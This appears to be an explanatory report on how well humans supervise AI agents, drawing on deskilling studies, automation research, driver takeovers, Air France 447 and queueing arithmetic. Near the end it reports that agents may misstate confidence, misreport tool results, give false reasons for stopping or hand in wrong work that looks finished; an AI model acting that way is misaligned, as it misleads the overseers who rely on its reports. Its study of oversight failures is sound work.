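A reviewer who regards misses and false alarms as equally bad should aim to be right as often as possible. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 if half the work is faulty, which catches 84% of the faults. If only 1% is faulty, the best criterion is 2.3, which catches about 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion goes back to 0. When faults are rare, a reviewer's reluctance to object is therefore a mistake only if misses are much worse than false alarms, as they are in cancer screening and much software.

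The calculation for whether to check at all is simpler. Suppose a ten-minute check catches 40% of silent defects, roughly the rate in the experiment, and each defect caught saves a day (480 minutes) of later work.

time saved per check = share of tasks with a defect × 0.4 × 480 minutes

If one task in 50 has a defect, a check takes ten minutes and saves just under four on average, so the supervisor should skip it. If one task in ten has a defect, the check saves 19 minutes. It breaks even when about one task in 19 has a defect. But if a defect would take 100 hours to put right, because wrong invoices have gone out to thousands of customers, the check breaks even when one task in 240 has a defect. The developers who let an agent work unchecked on a prototype but read every line of a shared system are following this logic, whether or not they have done the calculation.

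### When the supervisor cannot see the error rate

The argument is weak where it relies on supervisors not knowing how many defects there are. Suppose one task in ten has a defect and each check takes ten minutes. Someone who checks all of their first 100 tasks will spend 1,000 minutes and catch about four defects, which saves 1,920 minutes at 480 minutes per defect. They can see that checking is worthwhile without knowing the true defect rate, because they can count the defects they catch.

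A supervisor who doesn't check finished work learns only about the defects that come back to them. Suppose one in six comes back, while colleagues deal with the others or the defects stay undiscovered for years. Out of 100 tasks, the supervisor hears about fewer than two defects. At that apparent rate, even a perfect ten-minute check would save only eight minutes per task on average, so they continue not to check. Their reasoning is sound, but it relies on a defect rate that is too low, and skipping checks keeps them from correcting it.

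Luck can put a careful person in this position. With the same figures, a supervisor has a 44% chance of checking their first 20 tasks and finding no faults. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described examining an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Twenty clean checks can give a supervisor the same confidence even when one task in ten is defective.

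People who keep checking can also miss faults. Suppose their ten-minute check catches four of the ten defects in 100 tasks, and they confidently pass the other six. If they think the check finds nearly everything, they have no reason to look for a better one. Yet a 20-minute check that caught 80% of defects would save about 18 minutes per task after subtracting the time spent checking, compared with nine for the ten-minute check. To find out what their check misses, they would need a second reviewer, a record of later failures traced back to each task, or deliberately planted errors.

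Security flaws can go unnoticed for a long time because a vulnerable program can work normally until someone attacks it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, looked at "vibe-coded" changes, where people leave the programming to the agent. An automatic scanner found that these changes introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together. People may vibe-code different kinds of project, and a scanner detects only patterns it has rules for, so these ratios don't measure how carelessly people reviewed the code. The agents in these sessions also rarely signalled uncertainty, so reviewers had to guess where checking would be most useful.

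## Does supervising wear away the skill needed to step in?

Bainbridge expected people who stop running a process to lose the skill of running it, though she cited no study that had measured the loss. Researchers have since tested pilots, doctors and programmers. They found fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but much less evidence that they lose skills they already have. Hardly any of the people tested were supervising AI agents.

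The question matters because skilled programmers catch more of an agent's silent defects. Suppose a programmer has supervised agents for a year and now can't find a rounding error in a billing program on her own. She may have lost the skill, which researchers call deskilling. To show that supervising caused the loss, they would have to test the same people without AI before and after a year of supervising, and compare them with similar people who kept programming by hand.

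Or she may never have acquired the skill, because agents were already doing the work when she started. The best evidence of this would come from randomly assigning learners to work with or without AI and then testing everyone without it. She may also still have the skill but be making less effort, because an agent usually finds such errors for her. In that case, her performance should recover soon after she learns that no agent will find them.

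What her employer should do depends on whether she lost the skill or never learned it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as easy to notice, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, and in principle simple to fix by bringing back the practice. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison and needs to be taught.

### Airline pilots

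Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average, almost three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along a route the pilots enter beforehand. The researchers had them fly with different parts of the automation switched off and counted their errors.

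The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with all the steering aids off, but when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude 10% of the time, compared with 2% on autopilot. They had more trouble controlling their speed, especially when they had to abandon a landing and climb away.

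They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where the plane was and what they had to do next. Seven missed the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

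Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator failed, only nine identified the problem.

This looks like deskilling, since all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in navigating by beacon and none still practised it. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no comparison group, so they could not show that these pilots had ever done better. In an older experiment that they cite, from 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them before and after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but had become worse at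 skills such as recalling procedures and picturing the plane's position.

Those people did not fly at all for four months, whereas an airline pilot spends much of every flight watching a computer navigate. Watching may be enough to preserve the skill if the pilot follows what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer navigated, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), though with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Daydreaming may also cause errors by itself, even in pilots who have kept up their skills.

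### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

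The AI ran on some days, according to a random schedule, but the main comparison is between two periods. The study is therefore not a randomised experiment, and anything else that changed between the periods could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients were also slightly younger, although the drop remained after an adjustment for age and sex. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

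*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. One is that two other measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and a larger study might well have confirmed that drop. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, hardly changed.

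Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. But a change in the patients or the workload would lower both rates, with and without AI, and that is what happened. (A real loss of skill, combined with an AI system that didn't help much, would look the same.)

If AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. These doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and they still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before. It seems more likely that they were making less effort. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to an AI system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

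A newer Norwegian trial fits this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The comparable Polish figure was 0.70, so a lasting drop of that size is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

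Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the final measurement. The effect may therefore be temporary. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival groups.) But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

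Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy with AI said they had become slower without it. This is plausible, but it is self-reported and doesn't show that their plans got worse.

### Programmers learning something new

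Researchers have better evidence that people fail to acquire skills than that they lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

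Anthropic reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study there, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI users were not reliably faster either, because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. An earlier trial run with 20 people found a larger gap in scores, in the same direction.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted people into six groups after watching recordings of their screens.

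| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
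| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people in the top three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But they chose how to use the AI, and curious people might have learned more under any conditions. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. People who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that typing teaches little unless people think about what they type.

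The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, while those with AI ran into one and so had less practice at working out what had gone wrong. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap, though Shen and Tamkin arrived at it after seeing the results. They also paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. Someone who needed Trio for their job would have had more reason to learn it.

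Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing supervision. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own program from memory, and those who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower.

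Among the agent's users, the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The file-by-file group had also done better on an earlier test of web programming, so some of the difference already existed. Even so, that group understood their programs less well than the average chatbot user, which suggests that reading code builds less understanding than writing it. Weaker students using the agent also handed in first versions as good as those of stronger students, which hid differences in ability.

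None of these students had lost a skill, and a few hours with the code might have taught them what they had missed. The consultants in a trial that *Brainrot* (2026) describes had not lost a skill either. Almost 1,000 people at Boston Consulting Group tried data-science tasks, and those with AI did better. According to Shen and Tamkin, the advantage disappeared when they no longer had the AI, so they had used its skill without acquiring it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review with a similar pattern, in which people did better while they had AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost it.

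AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, when they worked independently. The sample is very small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. An AI system that marks a polyp shows trainees what they overlooked and leaves the examination to them, whereas an assistant that writes a program does the work a programmer would have learned from.

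In a study often cited in this debate, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity while people wrote essays with different amounts of help. *Brainrot* reports that the more help people had, the weaker the connectivity between parts of the brain. This shows that the brain works differently when something else does part of a task, as one would expect of someone using a calculator, but the study didn't measure how well people could write without help.

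### From using an assistant to supervising an agent

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from research like this that "oversight degrades the overseer", but most of the evidence they cite comes from people using AI, not overseeing it. The Polish and Norwegian doctors carried out every colonoscopy themselves. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a chat assistant but put the code together themselves. These results apply to supervisors only if checking work gives people little practice in doing it, and if the skills they stop practising are the ones they need for checking.

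Supervising probably wears away skill in careless supervisors, and does so only partly in careful ones. Casner and colleagues' pilots were the only people in these studies who had supervised a machine for years, and those who kept their minds on the flight navigated better. Balepur and colleagues' students understood more when they reviewed each file. Both findings are correlations in small groups, but they suggest that the effect depends on how someone supervises. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users have to do even less with an agent. That seems likely, though a person who has to explain to an agent exactly how a refund should change an invoice is also thinking about the problem.

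Nobody seems to have tested programmers' unaided skill before and after months of supervising agents. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Most said they spent less time on nearly every development task when they used AI, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. This supports the view that supervisors get less practice, but it doesn't show that their skills decline. The survey recorded only the engineers' perceptions, and agents have become far more capable since then.

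*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds of questions and reports "skills erosion". By the third round, 74% were consulting AI on difficult problems. But the evidence for erosion is people's confidence in solving problems and checking answers, and how much they used AI. People can lose confidence because their skills have faded or because they have learned how often they used to be wrong.

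*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show people using the skills they have, not whether they are gaining new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. A year-long experiment would also need programmers willing to work without AI. When Shen and Tamkin first piloted their study, between a quarter and a third of the people told to avoid AI for about an hour used it anyway.

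### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can fix a syntax error by searching the web or asking an AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues more broadly that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they would now do worse alone, and that research on earlier technologies is mostly evidence against lasting harm. If every colonoscopy in Poland used AI, it would hardly matter how well doctors did without it, as long as doctors with AI found more than doctors used to find alone, but in the Polish study they did not.

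This argument works less well for supervisors. A doctor whose skill has faded can rely on the AI because it is usually right. But a supervisor's skill matters most when the agent has made a mistake, and then neither that agent nor a second one that tends to miss the same errors is much help.

Supervising may also build skills of its own. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI and evaluating and correcting its output. Someone who does this all day presumably gets better at giving clear instructions and learns where agents tend to go wrong. But the experiment with silent defects provided no evidence that such experience helps people catch errors.

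The most reassuring argument is that people can regain a skill. If the Polish doctors were making less effort, a few weeks without AI might have been enough to restore their performance, and relearning something is usually faster than learning it the first time. But people need the right kind of practice. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Supervisors also have to find out, before they need the skill, that it has faded.

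### The skills a supervisor of agents needs

Shen and Tamkin argue that overseeing AI-written code depends more on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it than on writing code. A supervisor's other tasks require similar skills, such as knowing what a command will do or working out what state a half-finished job is in.

The skills needed to step in are mostly the ones that looked weak in the studies. The pilots could still handle the controls, which is perhaps closest to typing code, but many lost track of the flight or failed to diagnose a faulty instrument. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it in finding errors. The gap was smallest in reading code, probably because both groups had read plenty of it.

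But the pilots had probably lost these skills, while the programmers had failed to learn them for a library that was new to them. No study has shown that someone with ten years' experience of finding errors in Python gets worse at it by supervising agents. The pilots' results make such a decline plausible, particularly for people who stop following what the agent does.

Long experience does not protect people from failing to learn, however. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been programming for at least seven years, and those with AI scored lower at every level of experience. Each program an agent writes is new to its supervisor, much as Trio was to the participants. A veteran programmer could keep all her skills and still be unable to repair the billing program, because an agent wrote it and she has never had to work out how it handles refunds.

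## Are the hardest cases left to the people least ready for them?

The claim is that the cases automation leaves to people are harder than average, and that whoever gets them is less ready than someone who had been doing the work all along. The first part is mostly arithmetic. Testing the second requires experiments, and those with students have produced different results from those with professionals.

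### What automation leaves over

Suppose an expert settles 1,000 billing disputes a year. She gets 1% of the 900 routine ones wrong and 20% of the 100 hard ones. Then her company gives the routine disputes to an agent, which gets 0.1% of them wrong.

| | Errors on routine disputes | Errors on hard disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert settles everything | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Agent takes the routine ones, expert stays as good | 0.9 | 20 | 20.9 |
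| Agent takes the routine ones, expert gets 30% of hard ones wrong | 0.9 | 30 | 30.9 |

If she stays as good as she was, errors fall from 29 to about 21, but her own error rate rises from one dispute in 34 to one in five. This is a selection effect, because the agent now handles the easy cases that used to keep her error rate low. Her manager could easily conclude that working alongside an agent has made her judgement worse. To check, the manager would have to compare her error rate on hard cases before and after the agent was introduced.

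If lack of practice raises her error rate on hard disputes to 30%, the total is about 31, slightly worse than before the agent arrived. The break-even rate is:

(29 − 0.9) ÷ 100 = 28.1%

Between 20% and 28.1%, the irony of automation is real because she has become worse at the only work she has left, but the company still makes fewer errors than it did without the agent.

How much worse she can get before the company is worse off depends on how common hard disputes are and how much they matter. If only 10 of the 1,000 disputes were hard, she would have made about 12 errors before, and the total would now be about 11 even if she got all ten wrong. But if the mix stays as it was and an error in a hard dispute costs ten times as much as one in a routine dispute, the break-even rate drops from 28.1% to 20.8%, which leaves her almost no room to get worse.

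Bainbridge wrote that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult, which is a stronger claim than that only the difficult parts remain. One reason could be that easy cases provide information that helps with hard ones. For example, someone who settles routine disputes all day may notice that refunds have been going wrong since Tuesday, so she already has part of the explanation when a baffling refund case arrives.

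The cases that AI agents leave to people may be easy for people, because an agent gives up on what is hard for agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' abilities as "jagged" compared with people's, strong in some areas and weak in others. For example, a missing password can stop an agent completely, but a person can supply it in ten seconds. This selection leaves supervisors with hard work only to the extent that people and agents find the same things hard.

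### Losing track of what the system is doing

The main idea behind the second part of the claim is situation awareness, which psychologists divide into three levels. A person sending out monthly invoices by hand sees that 300 have gone out (perception), understands that these cover only customers from A to M (comprehension), and expects complaints if the rest don't follow by Friday (prediction). Someone watching a program do the job may see the same 300 on a screen without knowing which customers they cover or expecting complaints.

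The out-of-the-loop problem is that people take over a process more slowly and less well when they have been watching it instead of running it. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, include two difficulties under this heading: detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. A loud alarm solves the detection problem, but people still have to work out the system's state.

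In a classic experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI program, to help with it. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much control people had kept while the system was working also mattered a great deal. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking information in. A laboratory task is too short for people to lose much skill, so this result suggests that supervisors can be slow to step in even when their skills are intact.

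In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. They were testing what they call the lumberjack effect, the idea that "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people did better on routine work and found it less demanding, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed.

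Only nine of the experiments measured how well people resumed the task by hand after the automation failed, and in five of those, more automation made them do worse. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis could only rank the conditions, which shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

People seemed to suffer most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This finding rests on few experiments, but if it holds, it is bad news for people who supervise agents, because choosing what to do is part of what makes a system an agent.

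### Does it happen to professionals?

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic control-room simulators, doubted that the results applied to anyone else. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis with other participants, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Most of the effects in those four were zero. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers gave a result for resuming the task by hand, and more automation made no difference to it.

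Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews on procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power station, varying how much of the work a computer did. With more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with failures, their workload did not change, and their situation awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this did not test the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer that guided the crews through the procedures kept working, and a working computer may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. There were only eight crews in each condition, so a real effect might not have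 shown up. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased.

These are good objections to the experiment, but they don't show that professionals suffer from the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept this, and say that the question remains open for real workplaces. Balfe and colleagues report contrary evidence in *Impact of Automation*. In a complex control task, people reported a lighter workload with more automation even when things were going wrong, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Professionals may plausibly cope better because they know the system well enough to work out quickly what state it is in. If so, the protection depends on knowledge that later generations of supervisors may not have.

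The argument over the valve depends on what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation incidents to show that a narrow definition leaves out things that go wrong in practice. The definition matters for AI agents too. Suppose an agent stops because the company's payment server is down. Its supervisor can still use the agent to search the logs and suggest causes, much as the crews in the simulator still had their computer. If the agent stops because it misunderstood how refunds work, the supervisor can't trust its help. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is reassuring about the first kind of failure but has little bearing on the second.

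### How long drivers take to take over

The best measurements of takeover come from cars that drive themselves under some conditions and alert the driver to resume control when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers in those studies took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

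Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so these figures don't show how much time they need. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review, which found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Faster responses don't mean drivers are better prepared, since Liang and colleagues report that tight deadlines lead to overreactions and worse driving.

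Drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the takeover request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through one takeover in the same experiment. That last result is a problem for reliable systems, whose supervisors may be facing their first takeover in months. Harder situations also slowed drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds.

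Average response times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some individuals could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers. A quick response isn't necessarily a good one, either. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, typically when the wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of the way. A driver can do that without having understood what is in the road.

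Better situation awareness doesn't always help people take over from automation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews experiments in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not reliably take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Stress and mental load seemed to matter more. So a supervisor could understand what is happening and still do badly because there is too much to do at once.

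The exact number of seconds matters little when an agent can wait until tomorrow for its supervisor. The gap between responding and understanding is more relevant, since anyone can click "continue" in under three seconds without understanding the situation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly the plane by hand, at night, while the captain was resting. The same fault disabled the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft.

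The plane was flying normally when this happened, and it would have kept doing so if the pilots had left its angle and engine power roughly unchanged. The airspeed readings were valid again within a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he couldn't work out what was happening either. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

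Both parts of the claim apply here. The autopilot flew the easy hours and disconnected when the instruments became unreliable. The pilots who took over had been watching, and one had just come back from a break. They also had no time to work out what was happening, because a plane at 35,000 feet can't stop.

The crash is weaker evidence that automation had worn away the pilots' skill. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or for flying by hand there, so they may never have had the skill. The warning also stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computer to accept, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. A pilot in constant practice might have found that confusing too.

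The BEA looked at more than a dozen earlier cases in which Airbus crews lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and all of the crews kept control. A single accident can show how a handover goes wrong, but not how often that happens. Counting the accident, crews lost control in only a small minority of these cases, even though the cases were hard and the pilots in all of them spent most of their time watching an autopilot.

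### Handing over and failing quietly

The autopilot disconnected because it could detect that its readings disagreed. An agent that meets a case it can't handle may stop and ask, but it may also fail to notice the problem and produce a wrong answer that looks finished. The supervisor then has to find an error that nothing has flagged, rather than solve a case the agent has handed over, and may not know that the case was hard.

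In the example of the billing disputes, the agent recognised every hard case and passed it on. Suppose instead that it mistakes some of the hard disputes for routine ones, keeps them, and gets half of those wrong. The expert is as good as ever and still gets 20% wrong. If the agent keeps *m* of the 100 hard disputes, the total is:

errors = 0.9 + 0.5*m* + 0.2 × (100 − *m*)

At *m* = 27, this comes to 29, the same as before the company had an agent. An agent that overlooks about a quarter of the hard cases can therefore cancel the whole gain, even if nobody loses skill. Bainbridge's argument about unprepared operators wouldn't apply to those 27 disputes, because no operator saw them.

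There is reason to expect that agents will often fail without alerting their supervisors. Reid and colleagues note that agents frequently misstate their confidence and lose track of long tasks, and that an early error in a long plan affects every later step. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents may also call a real tool with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. In such cases, even an agent that stops may give its supervisor a false reason for stopping.

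But agents do hand over many cases. Anthropic's agent, for example, often stops to offer a choice between approaches. That choice may be hard or just a matter of taste, so the number of stops doesn't show how many hard cases reached a person. To measure that, researchers would have to give agents tasks of known difficulty and count how many they hand over, how many they get right, and how many they get wrong without comment.

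If agents get better at recognising their limits, they will pass more of the hard cases to supervisors. The company would make fewer errors, but the supervisor's job would become more like the one Bainbridge described.

### What a supervisor has to reconstruct

Suppose an agent has spent three hours moving a company's invoices to a new billing program. It stops and reports that the totals in the old and new programs differ by $212. The supervisor, who has been in meetings, has to decide what the agent should do next.

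They first need to know what has changed, such as which files the agent edited and which invoices it moved, and then what the changes mean. The $212 might come from a refund rule that the agent rewrote in the first hour, or from an error in the old program that the new one corrected. They also have to predict what will happen if the agent continues. If its next step is to email customers their new balances, a mistaken "yes" will be hard to take back. They start with almost no knowledge at any of these three levels of situation awareness.

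Mitchell and colleagues list what someone approving an agent's actions has to keep in mind: its goals, its plan, what it has already done and what it is doing now. The record of all this is long and spread over different parts of the system, some of which may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks. It can be impossible in practice to find out even why the agent chose a particular tool. There is also too much to read. If the agent kept writing at the rate of a typical short turn for those three hours, the supervisor would face over half a million words, or about 38 hours of reading. This extrapolation is crude, but the estimate would have to be 70 times too high for the reading to fit into Bainbridge's half-hour in the control room.

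So the supervisor relies on a summary that the agent probably wrote, and any misunderstanding about refunds is still in it. The supervisor needs enough independent knowledge to ask whether the refund rule changed, which is easier for someone who helped write the old program.

A pause helps a lot, and would have saved Air France 447 if aircraft could pause. The supervisor can spend an hour on the $212, ask a colleague, or run both programs on ten invoices and compare the results. But they still have to use that time to find out what happened. A pause also works properly only if nothing else changes in the meantime. With half the invoices in the new program, customers keep paying and colleagues keep entering charges, perhaps in the wrong program, so the supervisor has more to reconcile the longer they take.

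Pausing is harder still when the work involves other organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent from systems where several organisations' agents deal with each other and no organisation can control the whole. A company can stop its own purchasing agent, but not the supplier's agent, which may already have accepted the order and booked a lorry. The supervisor is then in a position closer to that of Bainbridge's operators.

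### One person, many agents

A person supervising ten agents can't keep a current picture of each, so every request for help starts cold. Requests also have to queue. Suppose seven arrive each hour at random, and each takes the supervisor six minutes on average, sometimes much less and sometimes much more. The supervisor is busy 70% of the time, which sounds comfortable. The standard formula for a queue like this is:

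average wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × average time per request

This gives an average wait of 14 minutes. Suppose a request takes eight minutes instead of six because the supervisor remembers less about each agent's work. The supervisor is then busy 93% of the time, and the average wait rises to 112 minutes. Real queues would not grow quite so long, because agents waiting for an answer send fewer new requests. But the company then pays for idle agents, and the time pressure that a pause was supposed to remove returns, because the supervisor knows that every minute spent understanding one problem holds up all the others.

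The requests may not be independent, either. If the payment server goes down, ten agents can stop within a few minutes, each describing the problem in terms of its own task, and the supervisor has to realise that they all have the same fault. When the agents also work with each other, the fault can lie between them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which one agent failed to pass on information that another needed, or failed to ask for it. Each agent's own record might then look sensible. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of such systems can become overloaded, with events happening faster than people can intervene.

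A company can send a hard case to someone other than the person watching the agent. The operators Bainbridge described could call someone more experienced, though she pointed out that this person would be no use either without recent practice. Referring a case is easier with agents than it was in a control room, because the work can usually wait and a specialist can open the same files from anywhere. A billing expert who still settles some disputes by hand might get the $212 question and answer it in five minutes. The third claim is false in a company that works this way, because the hardest cases go to the people best prepared for them.

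## Which remedies keep a supervisor effective?

Passing hard cases to an expert works only if somebody notices them. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to keep supervisors alert, sceptical and skilled, and think companies should use several at once. Most come from radar rooms, airports, hospitals and control rooms. Researchers have tested only a few on people supervising agents: showing reviewers how their earlier work failed, asking for fewer approvals, improving what the supervisor sees, and having a second AI model do the checking.

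### Breaks, rotation and feedback

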